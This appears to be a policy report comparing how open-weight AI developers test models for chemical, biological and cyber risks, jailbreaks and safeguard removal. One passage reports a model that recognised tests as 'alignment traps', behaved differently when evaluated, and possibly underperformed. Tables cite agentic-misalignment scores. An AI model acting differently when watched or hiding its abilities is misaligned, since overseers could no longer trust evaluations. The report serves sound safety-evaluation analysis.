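| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower (inferred) |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower (inferred) |

Loss of control here includes whether a model could hide its abilities during tests, escape monitoring or speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to evaluate it.

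The cyber level rose in three months because the model improved sharply. The scores below come from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which also has results for rival closed models.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (virology) | 49.7% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 87.3% | 88.0% | 78.2% |
| WMDP, biology | 88.4% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
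| Cybench | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100% |
| CyberGym (software flaws) | 43.5% | 59.0% | 81.8% |
| CyScenarioBench (longer attacks) | 0% | 0.5% | 26.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | 47.7% | 1.1% | 0% |

Muse Spark 1.1 solved nearly all of the Cybench tasks but almost none of the longer attack scenarios, so Meta was fairly cautious not to rule out a high cyber risk. The biology scores hardly changed, and Meta found no new kinds of chemical or biological danger in version 1.1.

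Meta also tested Muse Spark 1.0 on what it calls bottlenecks, the specific obstacles that would otherwise stop a real attacker. The model scored 66.7% on those for chemical threats, compared with 53.3% for an unnamed open model, and 50.0% on those for biological threats, compared with 56.3%. Both models scored 92.0% on those for carrying out an operation. An attacker could therefore already get much of this help from a model that nobody can withdraw. This weakens the case that releasing Muse Spark's weights would add much risk, but it also suggests that the existing open model deserved more scrutiny than its developer may have given it.

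The refusal rates from April need more care because Meta ran the tests on the deployed system, whose outer safeguards stay on Meta's servers. Muse Spark refused 98.0% of requests on a biology test called BioTIER, against 75.4% for GPT-5.4, and 99.4% on a test about chemical agents. In July, Meta distinguished the model alone, the model with the surrounding safeguards, and a "helpful-only" variant without refusal training. By Meta's definitions, the model alone refused 97.7% of the BioTIER requests. This rate is nearly as high and is a better guide to what ordinary downloaders would get.

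However, trained refusals were only part of what brought the risk down to "moderate or lower". Meta also relied on measures to deter persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of users' activity. It designed and checked these safeguards for its API and its assistant, and has no equivalent for people who run the weights themselves. An outside red team also found a handful of jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) in version 1.0, and Meta fixed most of them before launch, but only in its assistant.

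The model became much harder to manipulate between the two versions. On StrongREJECT v2, which measures how often attackers get forbidden content, the success rate fell from 25.2% for version 1.0 to 0.5% for version 1.1. In April, however, Meta had reported a rate of 44.6% for version 1.0 on a test of the same name, using attackers that adapted over several messages. Meta must have changed either the attack or the scoring, so only figures from the same report are safe to compare.

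A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested Muse Spark 1.0 and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen. According to The Decoder, the model called some scenarios "alignment traps" and said it was being honest because someone was evaluating it. Meta investigated and found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Meta also found little sign that the model was deliberately underperforming, but conceded that a sufficiently strategic model could make its results look credible, a possibility that behavioural tests alone can't rule out.

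Between these reports, Meta released a version that reasons for longer. Meta repeated only the tests that longer reasoning was most likely to affect and carried over the existing safeguards, according to its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* of 3 June. Repeating only selected tests is sensible for a small update to a hosted model but would be riskier for published weights.

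### What Meta published with its open Muse models

Muse Spark Open is version 1.2, as Lambert had argued. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms this in its title. PyTorch is the programming framework that Meta created and recommends for customising the model. The reports on versions 1.0 and 1.1 therefore do not describe the weights that people downloaded.

In the model card, quoted by Lambert, Meta says the additional safety training is meant to make the model more robust "as a standalone model without system guardrails". This addresses the right problem, at least for people who do not modify the model. Meta also said the model met the release thresholds of its framework, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It put detailed results in the card and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

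As of 5 December 2026, 51 days after releasing the weights, Meta does not appear to have published the full report, though it linked to a separate document on evaluation methods at release. The missing report matters more than the 20-day delay in April because version 1.2 is the successor to version 1.1, which had reached or possibly reached the high level in two domains before safeguards were applied. Outsiders need to see how Meta went from that result to a release without server-side monitoring. They can test the weights themselves, but their findings can no longer affect the release.

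Meta was more open about Muse Glimmer, a far less dangerous model, in the card it published with the weights in August, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces. Meta's framework did not require an assessment because Glimmer is weaker than Muse Spark, but Meta did one anyway. It tested chemical and biological knowledge directly. For cybersecurity and loss of control, it reasoned that a model broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0 could not deserve a higher rating. That inference is reasonable because Meta had based Muse Spark's cyber rating mainly on what the model could not do.

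The card gives the following scores for Glimmer and three other open models. The Muse Spark 1.0 column, included for comparison, comes from the April report.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 41.5% | 50.6% | 45.9% | 58.9% | 54.4% |
| HPCT | 52.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| VCT | 37.0% | 43.5% | 33.7% | 48.0% | 49.7% |
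| WMDP, biology | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% | 87.3% |

MBCT and HPCT, like VCT, test practical knowledge. MBCT covers molecular biology and HPCT covers human pathogens. Meta used these scores to argue that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats, since larger open models know more. Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, beat Muse Spark 1.0 on three of the six tests. Meta had rated Muse Spark 1.0 as likely high-risk in this domain before safeguards, so it is hard to assume that Kimi K3 is much safer. The scores do not prove that Kimi K3 belongs at the same level, because Meta also considered the bottleneck tests, which are not in this table.

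### Google and OpenAI

Google published more about dangerous capabilities for Gemma 2, released in 2024, than for later Gemma generations. The technical report includes results on hacking, knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, persuasion, and the model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources. The 27-billion-parameter version solved 34 of 76 challenges in a fairly easy hacking suite, 1 of 13 in Google's harder internal suite, and none of 13 based on the training site Hack The Box. For comparison, Google's closed Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62, 4 and none, respectively.

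In the Gemma 3 report of March 2025, Google described multiple-choice tests of biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge and a separate test of chemical hazards. It called the model's knowledge in these areas low but gave no scores. Google also said that, because Gemma 3 was better at science than earlier versions, it had examined whether the model could help make harmful substances and found the risk low.

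Google's model card for Gemma 4 covers ordinary content safety: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. Google reports large improvements over Gemma 3 with few unjustified refusals, but gives no figures. It ran these tests without safety filters, which is the right way to test a model that people will download. The card has no results for chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber risk.

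Google probably ran more tests than it described. The Gemma 4 card says the model went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini, which include weapons and hacking, but readers can't check the outcome. For chemistry and biology, they can learn more about Gemma 4 from the scores in Meta's Glimmer card than from Google's own card. Gemma 4 did better than Glimmer on four of the six tests.

OpenAI published a model card with the gpt-oss weights in August 2025. The card reported that the models performed about as well as OpenAI's closed o4-mini on tests of refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI relied more on its tests of versions it had deliberately trained for harmful tasks.

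### Mistral

Mistral released the weights of Mistral 7B in September 2023 with almost no safety information. It called the version tuned for conversation a quick demonstration and warned that it had no moderation mechanism. In a paper 13 days later, Mistral described a test with 175 unsafe prompts. The model refused all of them when Mistral placed a recommended safety instruction before the conversation. But users can leave that instruction out, and Mistral gave no results for weapons or hacking. For Mixtral 8x7B, released in December, its published safety results were about social bias, and it warned that the model would follow any instructions unless the user told it to refuse some.

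Mistral may have done other tests and kept the results private. At the time, few developers published tests for dangerous capabilities, and both models were weak by today's standards.

In October 2026, Mistral arranged for outsiders to red-team a less moderated version of Large 4, as described above, but the safety figure it highlighted with the release was a 97% refusal rate for harmful cyber requests. It does not appear to have published the outsiders' findings, or scores for chemical and biological capabilities. A refusal rate is an uninformative result to highlight from such an exercise, because the red-teamers were supposed to find out what the model could do when it did not refuse.

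### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai

The main Chinese developers have published results from refusal and jailbreak tests more often than from tests for dangerous capabilities. Refusal and jailbreak tests measure whether a model produces forbidden content, not whether that content would help anyone carry out an attack.

DeepSeek wrote very little about safety in its January 2025 paper on R1 and reported no safety scores. It mentioned training the model to be harmless, and noted that R1 did worse than an earlier model on a test of Chinese facts because this training had taught it to refuse some of the questions.

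*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper on 17 September 2025, 240 days after DeepSeek released the weights. Reviewers had asked for more detail, including on safety, and DeepSeek added results from six public safety benchmarks, its own set of 1,120 questions, tests in 50 languages and more than 2,000 jailbreak prompts. It judged R1's built-in safety to be moderate, comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when R1 ran with the external risk controls that screen conversations on DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek advised people who run the weights themselves to set up similar controls.

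DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could write instructions for making explosives, that better reasoning could make those instructions more workable, and that fine-tuning a public model could remove its safeguards. However, it did not measure how much a user would gain from the model's help with weapons or hacking. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May, before any of this was public.

DeepSeek may have run more safety tests privately. The *South China Morning Post* reported in September 2025, citing a person close to the company, that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking. DeepSeek had not published the results.

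Alibaba published a small table of safety results for Qwen2 on the day of its release in June 2024. The largest model gave harmful answers to none of the prompts about illegal acts, 2.4% of those about fraud, 22.9% of those about pornography and 2.5% of those about privacy. GPT-4 had similar rates. The technical report for Qwen3, published in May 2025, had no comparable table, even though Qwen3 was far more capable.

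Moonshot AI tested Kimi K2 with Promptfoo, an open-source red-teaming tool, and published the results later in July 2025, after releasing the weights. The tests used requests involving harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security, first directly and then with several kinds of jailbreak. Kimi K2 handled about 98% of the direct harmful requests safely, but only about 65% under Crescendo, an attack that starts innocently and escalates over several messages. Moonshot also ran the tests on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so readers could compare the results. Automated attacks are less thorough than testing by skilled people with ample time.

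Z.ai tested GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions on topics such as ethics, illegal activities and mental health. The model got about 90% right, close to Kimi K2's score. This is weaker evidence than Moonshot's because a model can pick the safe answer from a list and still write something dangerous when asked. Z.ai has since helped write the framework for open-weight risks described earlier, which covers much more serious dangers. The framework describes what developers should test, but readers still need the results for each GLM model.

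In the table below, "none named" means the developer did not identify outside safety testers in what it published with or about the release. The developer may still have used some.

| Developer and release | Domains tested | Outside testers | Numbers published | Timing against the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (2024) | Cyber, chemical, biological, content | Specialists helped design the weapons study | Yes, but not the number of weapons-study teams | Same day |
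| Meta, Muse Glimmer (2026) | Chemical, biological, prompt injection, privacy; other risk levels inferred | None named | Yes | Same day |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open (2026) | Severe risks in Meta's framework | Apollo Research, for version 1.0 only | In the model card; full report promised | Card same day; full report apparently still unpublished after 51 days |
| Google, Gemma 4 (2026) | Content | None named | No | Same day |
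| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Content, jailbreaks; biology and cyber on modified versions | Outside experts consulted | Yes | Same day |
| Mistral, Mistral 7B (2023) | Content | None named | Yes, for 175 prompts | 13 days after |
| Mistral, Large 4 (2026) | Cyber | Partners and state authorities | Refusal rate | With the weights |
| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | Content, bias, jailbreaks | None named | Yes | 240 days after |
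| Alibaba, Qwen2 (2024) | Illegal acts, fraud, pornography, privacy | None named | Yes | Same day |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (2025) | None in the technical report | None named | No | No results published in the report |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 (2025) | Content, crime, misinformation, privacy, security | None named | Yes | Later the same month |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 (2025) | Content, by multiple choice | None named | Yes | The following month |

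## Tests that assume the safeguards will be removed

A refusal rate describes the model as its developer trained it, but people who download the weights can undo that training, and many do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in the opinion piece *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people have posted hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the safeguards deliberately removed since its release in August 2025. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper, an AI safeguards researcher at MIT, puts the total for all developers' models at about 7,000. An attacker who doesn't know how to remove safeguards can therefore download a copy from someone who already has.

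### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measure this problem in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable help with harmful requests, and the safety gap as the difference in that capability between the model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

The figures below are invented. Two models each receive the same harmful task many times, and both refuse 95% of the time.

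| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate as shipped | 95% | 95% |
| Task success as shipped | 3% | 0.5% |
| Task success without safeguards | 60% | 10% |
| Safety gap | 57 points | 9.5 points |

Suppose two models each attempt a harmful task only 5% of the time and refuse otherwise. Model A succeeds in 60% of its attempts, while Model B is bad at the task. A refusal test would give both models the same score. If the developer keeps Model A on its own servers, 3% (0.05 × 60%) is a fair first estimate of how often a user's request will succeed. If the developer publishes the weights, it should also consider the 60% success rate that users could reach by removing the safeguards.

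The gap can mislead if reported alone. A model with no safeguards has a gap of zero but may still succeed 60% of the time, so testers need to report the success rate without safeguards too. That is also the rate to compare with those of existing open models when estimating marginal risk.

### How the gap changes with size

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured the gap in five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They tested knowledge with the biology questions in WMDP and willingness to comply with 283 questions about biological weapons, then multiplied the share of correct answers by the share of requests the model complied with.

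Knowledge scores rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed them. But while most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, the altered models complied with up to 95%. At 95% compliance, the combined score for knowledge and willingness would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. With the safeguards on, the combined score stayed below 0.05 at every size except 70 billion parameters, where the original model was unusually compliant. A developer that tested only the released versions would have seen little sign that the largest model was more dangerous than the smallest.

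The gap also grew with size in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, but that makes only two model families. The score is also crude. WMDP offers four answers to each question, so random guessing scores about 25%, which inflates the small models' scores. Multiplying the two shares assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on the harmless ones in WMDP. Some of the altered models did noticeably worse on ordinary trivia questions, though others did almost as well as before.

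Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This barrier has weakened. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights, can run on two Apple desktop computers. Fine-tuning a model of that size is still much harder than running it, but, as Tse and colleagues note, only one group has to do it before everyone else can download the result.

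### What OpenAI asked about gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals shows what it can already do. A determined attacker could also train it to be better at the harmful task. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss before releasing it, to find out how capable the model could become and whether it would then be more dangerous than models people could already use.

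The researchers chose biology and cybersecurity, two of the three dangers OpenAI tracks in its risk framework. They left out the third, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

OpenAI imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure, can collect data on the harmful subject and can spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can train an existing one further. OpenAI simulated the attack using the reinforcement learning system it uses for its own reasoning models. It first trained a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing. It then made a biology version, trained on specialist material with a web browser, and a cybersecurity version, trained on 264 hacking challenges with a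 command line and a browser. OpenAI never released the altered weights.

OpenAI compared both versions with o3, then one of its strongest closed models. For biology, it used a form of o3 that did not refuse requests, to account for users who get around refusals. It also compared the biology version with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The comparison with o3 matters because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. Less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had begun treating another closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology, so a model at that level was already a near-term possibility.

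### What the biology and cyber tests found

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the human scores that OpenAI used as yardsticks in biology.

| Biology test | Human yardstick | gpt-oss after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% (a strong expert); 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
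| Virology troubleshooting, an earlier version of VCT | 40% (average) | Above |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert); 54% (stricter yardstick) | Below both |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (a strong expert) | Below |

The model was therefore good at answering questions about biology but worse than experts at working out why experiments failed. The first row also shows that a refusal rate reveals little about a model's abilities. The released model scored about zero on the long questions because it refused them all, while the altered model beat the experts on the same questions.

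Wallace and colleagues found that the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on the test of hard-to-look-up knowledge and lower than o3 on their other biology tests. In the model card, o3 scores higher on the hard-to-look-up test too. The figures differ slightly because OpenAI ran the card's tests on the final release version, and a one-point difference means little.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more sets of questions. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio finished, so OpenAI compared those models itself. Kimi K2 scored about the same as the altered gpt-oss on knowledge that is hard to look up, and the differences between gpt-oss and all three other models on the long questions were within the margin of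 error. But gpt-oss clearly beat them at finding errors in unpublished protocols, even before the harmful training.

In cybersecurity the extra training achieved very little. On professional-level hacking challenges the altered model improved by less than the margin of error and finished 3 points behind o3. OpenAI also built five simulated computer networks in which a model had to chain several steps into a full attack, and no model completed any of them unaided. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. It mostly failed because of weak general skills, such as managing its time and sticking with a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in those skills.

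### The reviewers and the decision

OpenAI asked for outside reviews of the method from METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The reviewers saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and spent an hour questioning the people who had done the work. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. The changes included new training data on debugging protocols and a new test built from protocols that are not online, which the model could not have seen during training.

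OpenAI explained why it did not adopt the other three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted every test repeated with software that generates several answers and picks the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little more from it.
- They wanted OpenAI to stop using the published-protocol test in its thresholds, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it as a signal that no other test gave.
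- They wanted an estimate of how much an open model could add by answering only the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused these test questions, so the result would reveal little about truly harmful ones.

The last answer is the least satisfying because an attacker might well use a closed model for most of a project and an open model for the parts the closed one refuses. OpenAI concedes in its reply that its questions were too harmless to measure this.

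OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either domain, even after the harmful training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, though Wallace and colleagues accept that it might add a little. They say both findings contributed to the decision to release.

Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI made this decision under its own framework and without external oversight. The reviewers improved the study, but they had no power to stop the release.

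### Whether OpenAI tried hard enough

OpenAI probably put more skill into the attempt than most attackers could. Few groups have a comparable training system, and OpenAI knew the model better than anyone. It also tried several other ways to improve the cyber model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points.

A failed attempt to make a model dangerous doesn't prove that nobody else can. Wallace and colleagues list the main weaknesses in their own test. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. For instance, it included many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and other researchers had got better results with software that divides an attack among several AI agents. They also didn't add back the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

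Partial evidence suggests that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on the biology text missing from its original data. OpenAI had not reduced the biology data for the closed o4-mini in the same way, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology once both models had been trained to stop refusing. But OpenAI didn't try restoring the missing text, and the paper still lists more training of this kind as a possible source of further gains.

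Repeated attempts could also make up for some lack of skill. OpenAI normally counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 tries. It estimated that with 367 tries the model would solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. Hundreds of failed attempts on a company's live network would probably attract attention, as Wallace and colleagues point out, but someone searching published code for flaws can try as often as they like without being noticed.

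The study also tested the model's answers, whereas the High level in biology concerns what novices can do. OpenAI could have given the altered model to beginners and measured their progress on a harmless laboratory task. Such an uplift study would have taken much longer. The results on failed experiments give some reason to think beginners would still have struggled, but they aren't conclusive, because a beginner may benefit from help that falls well short of an expert's.

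### Whether the comparison lasts

OpenAI didn't train the rival open models for harm, and it tested most of them without a browser. They would probably have scored higher with that training and a browser, so the comparison likely overstates how much gpt-oss added. The finding that gpt-oss added little as of August 2025 is therefore fairly safe.

Ranking gpt-oss against other open models is less informative about later years, because attackers can combine the same weights with better browsers, agent software and training methods as these appear. These improvements should help rival open models too, so gpt-oss may never stand out among them, but a ranking doesn't capture the increase in what all of these models can do.

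The models used for comparison also change. According to Lambert, without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models would have outranked the best Western one by October 2026. One of those Chinese models, Kimi K3, rivals Muse Spark 1.0, which Meta rated as likely high-risk before safeguards, on biology tests. A developer that checked only whether its model went beyond existing open ones could now find that a very dangerous model does so only slightly.

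For this reason, Özcan and colleagues criticise OpenAI's approach for relying on a standard that keeps changing. Wallace and colleagues had already warned that a series of releases could reach a high or critical level without any one of them making a clear jump. They propose considering absolute risk as well, as OpenAI did when it checked gpt-oss against its High level. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach that level, and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

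### Describing the attacker first

A worst-case test depends on which attacker the developer assumes. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe the attacker before they test, much as medical researchers register their planned analysis before a trial. Zhang wrote the proposal as a master's project at Tsinghua University and published it in August 2026. Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes, each divided into levels based on research into terrorism, biosecurity and computer security.

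OpenAI described its attacker more fully than most developers do, but the six attributes still reveal some gaps.

| Attribute | OpenAI's assumption for gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | High in machine learning, but unable to build such a model from scratch |
| Prior domain knowledge | Enough to collect data on the harmful subject |
| Organisational capacity | Not stated |
| Operational infrastructure | Strong training systems; nothing on laboratories or equipment for an attack |
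| Financial capacity | Millions of dollars for computing |
| Time horizon | Not stated |

The table also shows that OpenAI assumed a skilled, well-funded attacker, although its biology threshold is about novices. The two are consistent if a skilled group trains the model and novices then download it, which is plausible with open weights, but OpenAI didn't describe that route. It noted that some of its training data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have, which makes the test a stricter check on whether the model could help novices. When reviewers asked about attackers with few resources, OpenAI clarified its wording and left estimates of their costs for later.

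Writing the profile down in advance would make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient attacker after seeing the scores, and would let readers compare tests across companies. The framework by Tse and colleagues also includes the source of the threat as one of its four dimensions of risk. But a profile doesn't determine which attackers a developer ought to worry about, or how many of them exist. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, a limit that a better description of the attacker doesn't remove.

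### Who publishes such tests

Among the developers compared here, only OpenAI appears to have published the results of a full worst-case test of an open model, in which the company removed the refusals and trained the model for harmful tasks.

OpenAI has not had to repeat the worst-case test for a stronger model, because gpt-oss is still its most capable open-weight release. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that check content against a written policy. It didn't rerun the test on them, reasoning in their technical report that the earlier results still applied because it had fine-tuned them from gpt-oss without new biology or cybersecurity data. That reasoning is sensible, since the worst-case study had trained gpt-oss much more aggressively in both subjects.

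Meta has done some of this testing on its hosted models. Its report on Muse Spark 1.1 includes a variant without refusal training. But Meta mentioned no test with the safety training removed when it announced Muse Spark Open. Such a test would be especially useful for that model because Meta released it with support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as PyTorch announced the same day. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make its harmful versions of gpt-oss.

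Google tested Gemma 4 without its safety filters but did not report testing a version with the trained refusals removed. Wallace and colleagues cite the first Gemma report and Meta's Llama 3 paper, both from 2024, as examples of developers estimating harm by whether the released model refuses requests.

Mistral came closer with Large 4, because outsiders received a less moderated version of the model. If they measured what it could do, they ran something like a worst-case test for cybersecurity, though it apparently wasn't published.

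In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no published evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed. Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models about as capable as gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without comparable evaluations. DeepSeek's later test results for R1 and Moonshot's for Kimi K2 cover jailbreaks, which try to get around the safeguards without changing the model's weights.

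| Developer and model | Version with weaker or no refusals | Extra training for harmful tasks | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Yes | Biology and cybersecurity | Yes |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-safeguard | Relied on the gpt-oss study | Relied on the gpt-oss study | Reasoning only |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 (hosted) | Yes | None reported | Yes |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | None mentioned at launch | None mentioned at launch | Full report promised |
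| Google, Gemma 4 | None reported | None reported | No |
| Mistral, Large 4 | Reduced moderation, for selected testers | Expanded cyber capabilities; method not described | Apparently not |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Jailbreaks only | None reported | Jailbreak results |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | Jailbreaks only | None reported | Jailbreak results |

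## Risk thresholds that decide whether weights go out

A worst-case test measures what a model can do, but to decide whether to publish the weights, a developer also needs a rule about how much danger is acceptable. Several developers have written such rules into risk frameworks, which are published policies listing the dangers they test for and the results that block a release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable unless they could reduce it. They included Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu.

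These rules are easier to apply to hosted models, because a developer that publishes the weights gives up most ways to reduce a risk later.

### From a test result to a decision

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, starts with the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent. One is the spread of known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact to people with low or moderate skill. For each catastrophe, the framework describes threat scenarios, such as a small group learning enough science to complete a complex laboratory procedure. It then lists the abilities a model would need to help carry them out, such as PhD-level knowledge of the relevant speciality.

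Meta runs the simpler tests first. In cybersecurity, these are challenges with a single target and few defences. If the model solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, with ten tries at each, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and runs harder tests before any deployment. A model that succeeded on only 13% of its tries would reach that level if the tries were independent and the challenges equally hard (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 75%). A low threshold makes sense because crossing it leads only to more testing. Meta keeps the high-risk rating only if the model can do something much harder, such as breaking into a company-sized network from start to finish without setting off standard alarms.

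Meta then assigns the model one of three risk levels. A "moderate or lower" model could not contribute substantially to any threat scenario. A "high" model could contribute substantially to one if Meta deployed it. A "critical" model could do so while still in development, or would enable an attack that nobody could otherwise carry out, with no way to reduce the risk in the planned form of release.

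Meta can still deploy a high-risk model if it adds safeguards, tests them and finds that the remaining risk is moderate or lower. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards.

Every step changes if the developer plans to publish the weights.

| Step | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Attackers misuse the service | Attackers can also alter the model, run it unobserved and share copies |
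| Capability level | Test with the tools and prompts customers could use | Also train the model for harmful tasks, then test it |
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans | Mostly whatever is built into the weights |
| Remaining risk | Depends on attackers who use jailbreaks | Also depends on attackers who retrain the model |
| Approval | The developer can reverse it | The developer cannot reverse it |

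In its framework, Meta commits to testing for the worst case when it is considering publishing a model's weights. It says it will train the model in dangerous subjects to estimate the upper limit of its abilities, and judge the safeguards against attackers who can change the model "through continued training".

Applied strictly, these rules would prevent developers from releasing the weights of most high-risk models, because no known safeguard reliably survives retraining. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Other researchers found that fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples can defeat leading methods for making it forget dangerous knowledge.

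However, Meta's only numerical refusal standard concerns prompts. As an illustration, Meta would accept a model that safely handles at least 80% of the requests in BioTIER, the biology refusal test, and at least 40% when testers use typical attacks. The second figure is low, because if each attack had an independent 60% chance of working, someone who tried three would get an answer about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4^3). Meta says it may demand more where the model's abilities or the way it is deployed increase the risk, but gives no figure for open weights.

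### How Meta's rules changed

Meta published its first version, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025 and said it expected to update it. In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy called it refreshing that Meta, after its long campaign for open-source AI, acknowledged that some models might be too dangerous to release. But it criticised Meta for considering only misuse by people and leaving out the danger of a model acting against its developer's wishes.

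The change log in the April 2026 framework records how Meta changed the action for each level.

| Level before safeguards | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate or lower | "Release" | "Deploy" |

The difference is smaller than it seems from the labels. In 2025, Meta already planned to limit access to a high-risk model to a small research team while it worked to reduce the risk to moderate. But a rule that starts from "do not release" puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, which matters more when the release can't be undone.

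Meta also changed its main standard for rating a model's risk as high or critical. The old standard was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that it was essential to the outcome. The new one is whether the model could "substantially contribute to" a threat scenario, meaning that it was a material factor. A model that made an attack much easier but wasn't essential to it might not have met the old standard, but would probably meet the new one. So Meta now rates more models as high-risk, but a high rating is less of an obstacle to release.

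Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the April version "significantly updated and more rigorous", which is true in several ways. Meta added loss of control as a danger, named the executives responsible for decisions, promised a safety report for each major release and set out protections for employees who report violations.

Some of the numbers deserve more suspicion. On the day it launched Muse Spark 1.0, Meta published an illustrative limit that lets a model misbehave in at most 50% of cases on a test of whether it acts against its instructions or its users' interests. Muse Spark 1.0 scored 47.7% on the Agentic Misalignment test, according to the July report on version 1.1. Meta may well have chosen the limit before seeing the score, but outsiders can't tell, and a limit so close to the result gives little reassurance.

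On open weights, the February 2025 version required Meta's testers to consider how the company planned to release a model. The April 2026 version is more specific about attackers who retrain a model. It also commits Meta to promptly updating a model's safety report if circumstances, such as a move from closed deployment to open release, materially change the earlier assessment.

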